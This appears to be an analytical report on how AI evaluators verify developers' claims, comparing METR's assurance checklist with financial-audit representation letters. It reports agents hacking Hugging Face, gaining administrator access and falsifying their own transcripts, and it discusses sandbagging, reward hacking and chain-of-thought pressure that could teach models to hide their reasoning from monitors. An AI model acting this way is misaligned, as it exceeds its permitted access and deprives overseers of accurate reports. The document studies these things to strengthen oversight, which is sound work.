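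The fuller data changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler cases. So even a transcript that the developer hands over unaltered may be inaccurate.

Tracing messages could not reveal agents that took part in the attack without posting on the main board. It also depended on a copy of the board that OpenAI made on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to a system running the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, but could not rule it out.

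### What the investigators could not see

About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model that the investigators could not run. OpenAI had deactivated the model and said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

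OpenAI also set the dates, asking the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The formal window opened on 26 June, but the investigators saw just one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped an earlier message board. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps. It had disclosed elsewhere that agents had used such boards during training since May, and that the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation's scope excluded both matters, as well as how training had produced the behaviour.

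The investigators could not read most of what they did receive. Many transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft of a figure, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. They thought the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, which is probably true, but relying on Sol meant that they saw much of the evidence through summaries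 by the developer's own model.

OpenAI could then redact any non-public information from the published report except a high-level description of the scope and terms. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

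Some readers argued that such an investigation is not independent when the company chooses the dates and questions, can cut the text and can decide not to invite the investigators again. Others objected to the use of Sol, or thought the team was far too small. One thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI would not let them study how the agents' coordination began.

These readers are right that the investigation can't show why the agents behaved as they did or whether the incident was part of a pattern, and Wijk and colleagues list both questions as out of scope. But METR had also acknowledged beforehand that narrower early investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account,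 and no outsider would have discovered that the first 285 transcripts covered less than a third of the activity. OpenAI also twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data, which a company trying to hide the gaps would hardly have done.

### What an evaluator can ask for

An evaluator can make four requests before it starts reading. Financial auditors have a similar duty to test the information a company produces for them.

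**The full population count** is the number of records that existed before anyone chose among them. In the example at the start, an evaluator who received 9,910 transcripts and knew that the developer had 10,000 would know that 90 were missing, which would be more useful than reading another few hundred. The count should come from a source other than the person who prepared the data, such as the system that launched the runs.

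The **selection rule** should be precise enough for someone else to apply it and get the same records. OpenAI's final text search meets this standard, but a rule such as "relevant transcripts" does not, because two people could disagree about what is relevant.

The evaluator should have the right to draw its own random sample from the full population after the developer has fixed the list. This can work on a small scale when the developer can't provide everything. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not feasibly reconstruct the time of every action in the transcripts, so they estimated the times. They picked 20 actions, asked OpenAI for the true times, and found that their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

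A **log of exclusions** records what the developer removed, how much and why. The evaluator can then sample the removed records. The part of OpenAI's system that held the message board contained about 20 million entries. The investigators received the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual two letters. They worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million and confirmed that these did not look like deliberate messages. For Anthropic's scan, the log would list the environments in the missing 4% and the reason each scan failed.

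A developer may withhold some data to protect customers' privacy or its trade secrets. The evaluator could then write a search for the developer to run and ask for only the number of matches. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to run the search properly, but it would choose what to look for.

A random sample is unlikely to include very rare events, even when the data is complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched for incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during security tests, and found four. If each incident had left a single transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. For events this rare, the evaluator needs a search of every transcript, and a sample is mainly useful for checking whether the search works.

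Even when evaluators make these requests, a developer can't provide records of something it hasn't noticed. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems in January 2026. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so it could not have told METR during the March review of that model's sabotage risk. In its 2025 review, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, so that Anthropic's claims to have found nothing concerning would be more credible.

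## What do developers tell evaluators about training, and has it been right?

An evaluator that can't watch a training run has to ask the developer about it. METR began asking a standard list of questions in mid-2025, when it spent three weeks evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. It ran an automated monitor over 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), according to OpenAI's system card. But GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested, and in one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on. METR had taken no rigorous countermeasures, so it believed a sufficiently capable model could have sandbagged.

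METR thought GPT-5 would have needed an unlikely jump in ability to do this undetected. Whether such a jump had happened depended partly on how OpenAI had built the model, so METR listed its assumptions in the first assurance checklist and asked OpenAI about them. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its measurements and monitoring were not misleading.

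METR used the checklist twice more that year, first to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and then to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### What the checklist asks

METR cut the exact wording from its public GPT-5 report, as Sato, a METR employee, explained in an online comment. In October 2025, METR printed the full list as part of its Anthropic review, though without Anthropic's answers. It contains ten assumptions. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. They cover six subjects:

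- *Suppressed abilities.* The developer did not train or modify the model in a way that would silently reduce its ability to act autonomously or do AI research.
- *Hidden computation.* The model does not do enough computation between one visible token and the next to reason about something like sandbagging. It also has no surprising features that METR has not heard about, such as a scratchpad that many copies of the model share.
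- *The chain of thought.* There is no known reason for it to look misleadingly readable, faithful or innocent.
- *Sandbagging.* Nobody has observed the model playing dumb at any point in training, and the developer ran monitoring that should have detected it.
- *Access.* METR has what it needs to get roughly the best performance that the developer has seen internally, and it can read the model's raw reasoning and not just a summary.
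- *Contrary information.* The developer knows of no special reason why test results would mislead, and has not withheld anything that researchers would consider essential for estimating the model's maximum dangerous abilities.

The item on the chain of thought is the most detailed, with four parts. One is that the model received no negative reward for writing about scheming, deception, sandbagging or other misaligned behaviour. Another is that the developer did not directly optimise the chain of thought to be readable or to win human approval. This matters because a model can learn to write reasoning that people like even if nobody tries to penalise misaligned reasoning.

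### What each answer lets METR conclude

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. A test score mainly shows the least a model can do, so METR also used OpenAI's statements about training to argue that the model could not do much more than its score showed.

OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, which lets METR treat a failed task as a sign of inability. A developer might suppress an ability for a good reason, such as making the model safer to release, but somebody could later restore it with a little extra training. The word "silently" in the checklist distinguishes this kind of suppression from refusals, which an evaluator can see and get around by asking for a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A model that has lost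 an ability, or learned not to show it, gives a wrong answer with no sign that training was the cause.

METR cited OpenAI's statement that no direct training on the chain of thought would have discouraged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from discussing sandbagging. METR used the statement to interpret the absence of suspicious reasoning in the model's transcripts. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, reading 30 by hand and running a monitor over the other 51. The monitor flagged seven for sandbagging, all false alarms. In earlier tests, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, but those examples contained reasoning about sandbagging. If training had taught GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to leave such reasoning out, the monitor could have missed every case.

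METR's published summary of the answers also includes a statement that there was no particular reason to expect GPT-5's reasoning to be less monitorable than METR would assume. METR may have carried this over from its GPT-5 evaluation, but as worded, the statement doesn't cover the newer model.

The summarised statement about ways to improve performance changed between the two evaluations. For GPT-5, it was that there were no techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve the model's performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was that OpenAI had shared any such techniques and tools with METR. The second version is more useful when a developer has better tools, which is increasingly likely as developers build software around their models. Either version lets METR assume that its own set-up came reasonably close to the model's best performance.

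METR partly checked this by trying OpenAI's Codex software as a harness. The model did worse, with a time horizon of less than an hour, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. A technique could also help a good deal without helping "drastically". That was acceptable here because METR's conclusion had a wide margin. Even if a technique had doubled the time horizon to about five and a half hours, the result would have been within METR's confidence interval. For a model close to a danger threshold, METR would need a stricter statement.

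The statement that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results covers problems that METR did not think to ask about. For example, if OpenAI's researchers had seen the model finish week-long projects, this statement should have revealed it. But it covers only what OpenAI knew, and possibly only what the people who filled in the checklist knew, so it provides no assurance about anything that nobody at the company had looked for.

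OpenAI also stated that the capabilities METR measured were consistent with the increase in effective training compute. If OpenAI had used far more compute than before and the model had scored no better, METR would have had a reason to suspect sandbagging. METR gave this kind of evidence more weight than the clean transcripts, writing that the case against sandbagging rested "more importantly" on the model being in line with OpenAI's expectations, METR's own impressions and other benchmark scores. That made OpenAI's statement about the chain of thought less critical. But much of this other evidence also came from OpenAI, including the expectations and at least some of the benchmark scores.

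The November list covered two subjects that OpenAI's published summary for GPT-5 did not, one of which was whether the model had easy opportunities to sabotage the evidence about itself. OpenAI said it was not relying on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work. Anthropic could not easily have said the same of Opus 4.6, because its staff used the model extensively to fix the software for its own evaluations.

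The other assurance concerned METR's forecast that no OpenAI model would have a time horizon above 20 hours within six months. The forecast depended partly on how long OpenAI keeps similarly capable models in-house before releasing them. METR had guessed 60 days. OpenAI then shared confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. The public summary of this assurance discloses only that OpenAI provided such information.

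METR wrote that it had not independently verified any of these answers and that it assumed they were true. It had little time to verify them. METR sent the checklist on 5 November, received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November, and gave OpenAI a draft of its report four days later.

### How Anthropic's answer about Opus 4 changed

METR had more time with Anthropic, which shared a draft of its sabotage report on 20 August 2025. METR commented on a version from 26 October. Early in those two months, METR asked Anthropic to complete the checklist, and one of the answers turned out to be doubtful.

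Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for more detail about this and four other subjects, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors and a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and then revised parts of the risk report. Anthropic (2025) states in the published report that it made edits in response to the reviews.

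Neither company has said publicly how much pressure there was. METR's final review describes it as limited, and the finding that it "may not have been negligible" does not mean it was large. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to mislead METR, since Anthropic itself found and reported the evidence.

The correction mattered because one of Anthropic's three main claims in arguing that Opus 4 was safe was that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that a deceptive model had distorted the evidence for this claim, because such a model would also have had to hide its motive everywhere else, and work out how to do so without writing any of the plan down.

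METR replied that a model might hide a motive without planning to. It might naturally leave misaligned goals out of its chain of thought, or reinforcement learning could make this a habit. METR thought this was especially plausible if training had put pressure on the reasoning, "which was the case to a limited extent for these models". METR rated the issue as significant, meaning that it added real uncertainty about the claim but didn't overturn the report's conclusion.

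The pressure also affected how METR read another piece of evidence. During training, Opus 4 sometimes *reward hacked*, meaning it got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic penalised the hacks it caught, which could have taught the model to hack more discreetly. Anthropic pointed out that mentions of hacking in the chain of thought had fallen at the same rate as hacks in the code. It argued that the mentions should have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacks. METR did not think it was obvious which rate to expect, and wrote that the pressure on the model's reasoning was a reason to take the concern about hidden hacking more seriously.

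METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, largely because the model was not capable enough to do much harm in secret. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so evaluators then have to rely more on the chain of thought for reassurance.

METR's request for detail led to the correction. Its interview with an Anthropic employee turned up no substantial inconsistencies, which makes sense if people at Anthropic sincerely shared the original belief. An employee can say whether an assumption on a checklist holds based on a general understanding of company policy. METR's follow-up question, about the extent of the pressure, is hard to answer without looking at what happened in training.

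METR had also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and it found Anthropic's proposed steps for future models promising. Anthropic later publicly described how it had dealt with such pressures in Opus 4 and two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

### The errors that developers found later

In April 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than Opus 4.6. The report states that Anthropic does not train against the chain of thought, with two exceptions. First, some of the model's training examples came from transcripts of earlier models, and the filters that selected those examples could read the reasoning. Second, a technical error gave *reward code*, the software that calculates a model's score during reinforcement learning, access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes.

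The error affected three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic disclosed that the error had also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. About a month earlier, METR had published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. In that review, METR recommended that Anthropic investigate misaligned reasoning that the model might be obscuring, a kind of behaviour that such an error could encourage.

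Exposing a model's chain of thought to the reward code does not necessarily change what the model learns. If the code only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the model gets the same score whatever it wrote beforehand. But Anthropic disclosed that in some cases the reward code included *preference models*, AI models that score responses according to what people would prefer. If the chain of thought contains a plan to cheat, a preference model may well give a lower score, even if nobody designed it to judge the reasoning.

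Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, contained estimates for more models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| Model | Estimated share of training episodes with an exposed chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

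The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% from April, possibly because the new figures count only episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. But the list of affected models had grown. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed it had removed almost all sources of exposure, "only to discover additional sources" when it looked further. Mowshowitz therefore treats the figures as lower limits and doubts that Anthropic has found everything. That seems reasonable given Anthropic's record, though a company will also find more errors if it keeps looking.

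OpenAI had a similar experience. In early 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI referred to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to put optimisation pressure directly on the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. They announced that, from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards, OpenAI would report how well its models could control what they write in their chains of thought. In May, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

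OpenAI used language models to grade some of its training runs, and some of these graders could read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. OpenAI discovered this by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect such grading automatically. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

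### Whether the errors did any damage

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading probably did not substantially affect how well people can monitor its models. It shared an early draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, which mostly agreed. Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

OpenAI had compared a grader that could see the chain of thought with versions that could not. The grader with access agreed with the others about as often as two graders without access, given slightly different instructions, agreed with each other. So seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores. OpenAI also tracked a *monitorability score*, which measures how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.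 OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

This is good evidence against a large effect. Redwood Research was more worried about a rare effect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in one of every thousand attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goals while writing everything else as before. The monitorability score would not change, and the grader's scores would look almost the same as a grader's without access.

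Such attempts would be a tiny share of training, since one in a thousand of 1.5% is 15 in every million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) But reinforcement learning runs are now so large that even this share can be a lot of training. Two graders without access might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. If the run used ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, up to 1.5 billion tokens of training could have been affected. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but considers it commercially sensitive.

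OpenAI also deliberately graded chains of thought in experiments to see how much grading it takes to change them. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It was less sure the result would hold for rare admissions of bad motives, which might change at a different speed, and wanted OpenAI to test these directly.

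Redwood put the chance that the grading had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, Redwood thought the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because the model would have to reason about the action itself. But people would lose evidence about the model's goals. This is less reassuring for an evaluator like METR than for a company monitoring a model in daily use, because the company mainly needs to catch harmful actions, while the evaluator is trying to learn what kind of model it is before release.

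Redwood's agreement also depended on some trust in OpenAI. The first draft of OpenAI's post lacked crucial information, which OpenAI then added, but Redwood did not think the final version would convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

Anthropic was less reassuring about its own error, writing in April that it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, and that some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets was plausible. In its one relevant test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model solved mathematics problems just as well. This suggests that the model was not hiding information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. But the test could not show whether the model was leaving things out of its reasoning, because a paraphrase would leave them out too.

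By August, Anthropic had become more pessimistic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, the company now believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's chain of thought. It based this on the model's results on SHADE-Arena, the test of covert side tasks, but saw no signs that the reasoning had become less faithful in general. OpenAI's view that these accidents had little measurable effect is about its own models and does not extend to Mythos Preview.

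### What this implies for the statements METR received

OpenAI's list of affected models does not include GPT-5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the May disclosure does not show that OpenAI's 2025 statements to METR were false. If the scan covered those two models and works well, their absence from the list is some evidence that the statements were true.

The disclosures show that a developer can sincerely hold a wrong belief about its own training. OpenAI had a policy against putting pressure on the chain of thought and publicly restated it in early 2026. If an evaluator had asked about GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, OpenAI would presumably have said, wrongly, that there was no such pressure. Anthropic would probably have made the same mistake about Mythos Preview before it found the error. Staff can know the policy without knowing what input each piece of scoring software receives.

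Part of the checklist can be literally true even when the developer has made an honest mistake of this kind. METR asks Anthropic to confirm that there is "no known reason" for the chain of thought to look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic could have truthfully confirmed this before it discovered the exposure. Other items are more informative because they state facts that the developer could get wrong, for example that the model received no negative reward for writing about deception. An evaluator could also ask how the developer knows. The developer might reply "we have a policy against it" or "we scanned every training run", and the second is much better evidence.

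A developer could truthfully say that it put no direct training pressure on a model's chain of thought, and the chain of thought may still be unreliable. Redwood Research describes two ways this could happen. First, OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text that older models wrote, so a new model could inherit habits that the older ones picked up when their chains of thought were graded. Second, training that judges only a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, because a model that learns to avoid saying certain things in its answers may start avoiding them in its chain of thought. Redwood considers it plausible that both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. METR's full checklist partly covers the first, because it asks the developer to confirm that the model learned its chain of thought only from its initial training on text and from reinforcement learning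 on outcomes.

In June 2026, a month after OpenAI's disclosure, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a newer questionnaire, which METR had developed for its Frontier Risk Report. In its published summary, METR credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought and did not discuss the accidental grading. Knowing whether OpenAI had run its new scan on Sol would have helped readers tell whether METR was crediting OpenAI's policy against such training or evidence that none had occurred.

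METR did have some evidence of its own. Sol cheated often and fairly openly, and a model that had thoroughly learned to hide its misbehaviour would presumably have left fewer signs. This is evidence against heavy pressure on the chain of thought, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that worried Redwood, because a model could keep cheating openly in software tasks after learning never to mention a more dangerous goal.

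## What do auditing rules say about management's written statements?

Financial auditors also have to take a company's word for some things. An auditor can count the stock and check the invoices, but only the managers know whether there is another contract they haven't disclosed. Auditors therefore ask managers to confirm specified facts in writing, in a *management representation letter*.

International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 580 sets the international rules for these letters, and countries such as New Zealand and Australia have adopted it with few changes. New Zealand's version, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 580, Written Representations* (2026), from the country's External Reporting Board (XRB), labels each paragraph that departs from the international wording. The equivalent standard for US public companies is AS 2805, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight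 Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors.

Accountants also examine claims outside financial statements, such as those in a sustainability report. The international standard for this work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the IAASB, which also writes ISA 580. An accountant examining a developer's safety claims about a model would probably use a standard of this kind.

In the United States, one standard for such work, AT-C section 205, requires the organisation responsible for the claim to provide a written assertion before the accountant can do the job, according to the training provider CPA Academy. The PCAOB's AT Section 101 allows an accountant to report without a written assertion, but the report takes a different form and the accountant should restrict its use.

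An assertion is the claim that the accountant examines, while a representation is a statement that helps support that claim. For a hypothetical model M, "M poses a low risk of serious cyberattack" would be an assertion, and "we never trained M against its chain of thought" would be a representation. A written assertion prevents the developer from saying later that it claimed something narrower.

### Who signs and what they confirm

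Under AS 2805, the people with overall responsibility for the company's finances and operations, normally the chief executive and the chief financial officer, sign the letter. The auditor must also believe that the signers know about the matters in it, either directly or through others. ISA 580 also has auditors ask management for written statements. New Zealand instead has auditors ask "those charged with governance", usually the directors, because they are generally legally responsible for the accounts.

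A chief executive can't personally know everything in the letter. XRB notes that managers may need to ask specialists first, such as an engineer who understands the company's environmental liabilities or a lawyer handling claims against it. The auditor can ask the signers to confirm that they made the enquiries they needed to. The signers may also write that their statements are true "to the best of our knowledge and belief", which the auditor can accept if the right people are signing. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor can also get a separate statement from somebody closer to the facts, such as the person who keeps the minutes of board meetings.

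ISA 580 requires three statements in every audit:

- The signers have fulfilled their responsibility for preparing the financial statements.
- They have given the auditor all the relevant information and access that they agreed to give.
- The company has recorded all its transactions, and the financial statements reflect them.

Two of these are about completeness, which is the hardest thing for an auditor to test. XRB explains that an auditor could not conclude that managers had handed over everything relevant unless the managers confirmed this when asked.

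The PCAOB's list is longer and more specific. Managers confirm, for example, that there are no undisclosed side agreements and that they have passed on any complaints from regulators about the company's financial reporting. They also state whether they know of any allegations of fraud, including those from former employees or short sellers, who profit if the company's share price falls.

The signers can add exceptions. XRB gives the example of managers who confirm that they have provided all relevant information except what a fire destroyed. The auditor can treat this statement as reliable, but has to consider how much the missing records matter to the opinion.

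### The date and the materiality limit

Managers must date the letter no later than the auditor's report, and as close to it as practicable, because the auditor is responsible for considering events up to the date of the report. If a customer sues the company in the last week of the audit, a letter from the month before would not mention it. When managers confirm something partway through an audit, the auditor may need them to confirm it again at the end.

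The letter also covers every period in the auditor's report. A chief executive who joined last month still has to sign for the whole of last year. Under XRB's standard, new managers' absence during a period does not reduce their responsibility for the financial statements as a whole.

Under AS 2805, managers can limit some of their written statements to material matters, as long as they and the auditor have agreed on what "material" means. Under the PCAOB's model letter, an omission or error is material if it would probably change or influence the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the information. This test is slightly broader than asking whether an assumption is load-bearing, because information can influence a reader without reversing the conclusion.

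Suppose a company makes $50 million a year, and its managers and auditor agree to ignore unrecorded transactions below $100,000. That limit does not apply to fraud by managers or to the statement that the auditor has had access to all the financial records and minutes. If the chief financial officer stole $5,000, management would have to disclose it in the letter, because someone who steals a small amount may also have falsified the records that the auditor is using.

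### Necessary but not sufficient

The central rule in ISA 580 is that written representations are necessary evidence but "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own" about anything they cover. Even reliable representations do not reduce the amount of other evidence the auditor needs. Under AS 2805, similarly, representations are not a substitute for auditing procedures.

Auditors need the letter even when their own tests find nothing wrong. For example, an auditor looks for deals with *related parties*, such as a supplier that a director secretly owns. If the tests find no improper deals, the auditor must still get managers to state that they know of none, because the tests and the managers might each miss something the other would reveal.

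The rule is hardest to apply to management's intentions. The correct value of an investment can depend on whether the company plans to keep it or sell it, and the auditor may only be able to find out by asking. ISA 580 accepts that a written representation may be essential here, but the auditor can still consider whether the company has carried out such plans before and is able to carry out this one. If managers say they will hold a bond for ten years but the company will run out of cash next month, the auditor should not believe them.

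When evidence exists but the auditor can't examine it, AS 2805 does not allow a statement from managers to replace a procedure the auditor considers necessary on a material matter. The auditor must then either *qualify* the opinion, which means approving the accounts except for a stated problem, or *disclaim* it, which means giving no opinion.

Both situations arise in AI evaluation. A developer's plan for how long to keep a model in-house before releasing it is an intention, which an evaluator can compare with what the developer did with earlier models. But most of what evaluators ask about training has already happened and has left records. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic eventually examined their own code and logs to check whether the scoring software could read a model's chain of thought. By the PCAOB's rule, an evaluator that considers such a check necessary but can't do it should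 say that its conclusion is limited, even if the developer answers confidently.

METR disclosed that, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had not verified OpenAI's statements and was assuming they were true. Readers can therefore discount its conclusion accordingly. But a financial auditor could not give a clean opinion on that basis, because the PCAOB forbids auditors from assuming that management is either honest or dishonest.

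Auditors do not always follow their own rules. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes failures that the PCAOB found when inspecting audits. Some auditors responded to a risk of fraud only by asking people questions, when they should also have tested the records. They did so even though professional standards prohibited this and a regulator inspects their work. AI evaluators have neither such standards nor such a regulator, so they are probably at least as tempted to accept a plausible answer.

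### When the letter is wrong or managers won't sign

Suppose managers state that there are no side agreements, and the auditor then finds an email promising a customer that it can return all its goods. ISA 580 requires the auditor to do further work to resolve the conflict. If that fails, the auditor must reconsider the managers' competence, integrity and diligence, and what this implies for everything else they have said. The standard from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) has the same requirement. AS 2805 similarly requires the auditor to consider whether relying on the managers' other statements is still justified.

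After learning that Anthropic's SHADE-Arena results were unreliable, METR reasoned this way and became slightly more inclined to expect errors in Anthropic's other experiments. The same reasoning applies to statements about training. When a developer discovers it was wrong about whether its graders could read the chain of thought, an evaluator should ask how carefully the developer checked its other answers.

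Competence and diligence matter here as much as honesty, since the mistakes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about their training were apparently sincere.

Under ISA 580, an auditor with serious enough doubts may conclude that the company cannot be audited. The auditor may then consider withdrawing, where the law permits it, unless the board fixes the problem. If the auditor doubts the signers' integrity so much that the required statements are unreliable, the auditor must disclaim an opinion.

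The auditor must also disclaim an opinion if the signers refuse to make these required statements, even when every other test has gone well. If managers won't confirm that they have provided all the relevant information, any missing information could affect any part of the accounts, so the auditor can't deal with the problem by excluding one item.

The consequences are less drastic if managers refuse to make one of the other statements. The auditor discusses the refusal with them, reassesses their integrity and decides what to do about the opinion. The PCAOB's rule is a little more flexible than ISA 580 about refusals in general. Under it, any refusal rules out a clean opinion and is ordinarily enough for the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw from the audit, but the auditor may give a qualified opinion instead, depending on what the managers refused to confirm and why.

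### What the letter achieves

Management's written statement is weak evidence against deliberate fraud, because a manager who has been falsifying the accounts will presumably sign a false statement too. It is more useful against carelessness. XRB notes that a request for a written statement can prompt managers to consider the matter more rigorously than they would if the auditor asked in conversation. For example, a chief executive asked to confirm in writing that there are no undisclosed side agreements has a good reason to check with the head of sales first.

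The letter also makes it harder for managers to deny responsibility later by claiming that the auditor misunderstood them or that they didn't know the auditor was relying on their statements. Under AS 2805, the letter must also go to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, so they can see what the managers have confirmed and object if they know any of it is wrong.

In the United States, misleading an auditor can also be illegal. Since 1979, SEC Rule 13b2-2 has prohibited a company's officers and directors from making materially misleading statements to its auditors. The SEC extended the rule after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The extension, explained in the SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), prohibits officers and directors from taking any action to "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" an auditor. This prohibition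 applies if they knew or should have known that the action could make the company's financial statements materially misleading.

The words "should have known" mean that a person can break the rule through negligence. Several commenters on the draft wanted the SEC to punish only those who intended to deceive. The SEC refused because officers and directors could break the existing rule without such intent, and it did not want to weaken that rule. It added that it did not intend to hold anyone accountable for "honest and reasonable mistakes". An attempt to mislead an auditor can break the rule even if it fails.

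The extended rule also covers anyone acting under the direction of an officer or director, which can include junior employees, outside lawyers, and customers who send the auditor false confirmations. One commenter suggested that the SEC also list putting auditors under time pressure or giving them information late, when the purpose is to defraud. The SEC added no such examples to the rule but agreed that this conduct could violate it in some circumstances.

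If a similar rule protected AI evaluators, a developer would have to consider how well it had checked its answers. Before OpenAI built its system for detecting graders that could read the chain of thought, it might have had a good argument that its wrong belief was an honest and reasonable mistake. That argument would be much harder to make for a developer that has such a system but doesn't run it before telling an evaluator that no such grading took place.

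### How METR's checklist compares

METR's assurance checklist is the closest thing in AI evaluation to a representation letter. Both collect statements that the evaluator or auditor can't get elsewhere, and both cover information that the company might have withheld. They differ mainly in the context in which the statements are made.

| | Management representation letter | METR's checklist |
|---|---|---|
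| Signer | Normally the chief executive and chief financial officer, or directors in New Zealand | METR's published summary attributes the answers to OpenAI, not to a named person |
| Date | On or just before the date of the auditor's report | METR received OpenAI's most critical answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine days before it published |
| Duty to update | Managers reaffirm earlier statements for every period in the report, and sometimes sign an updating letter | OpenAI updated its answers to a newer questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR's summaries mention no duty to correct old answers |
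| Refusal | The auditor can't give a clean opinion | No fixed consequence |
| Falsehood | In the US, possible SEC action under Rule 13b2-2 | Rule 13b2-2 does not apply |

**Signer.** A checklist that an unnamed employee fills in may well be accurate, and an engineer who works on training probably knows more about it than the chief executive does. But the engineer may know only one part of the process. A senior signer would have to ask the people responsible for each part, including whoever maintains the scoring software, and would have a personal reason to make sure those people had checked their answers. An evaluator could get statements from both the employee and the senior signer, just as an auditor can get a separate statement from the person who keeps the minutes.

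**Date.** METR received those answers a day before it learned which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final. Under the auditing rule, OpenAI would have had to reconfirm all its answers for the final version, on or shortly before the day METR published. This would have taken little time and shown readers that the answers applied to the model METR was writing about.

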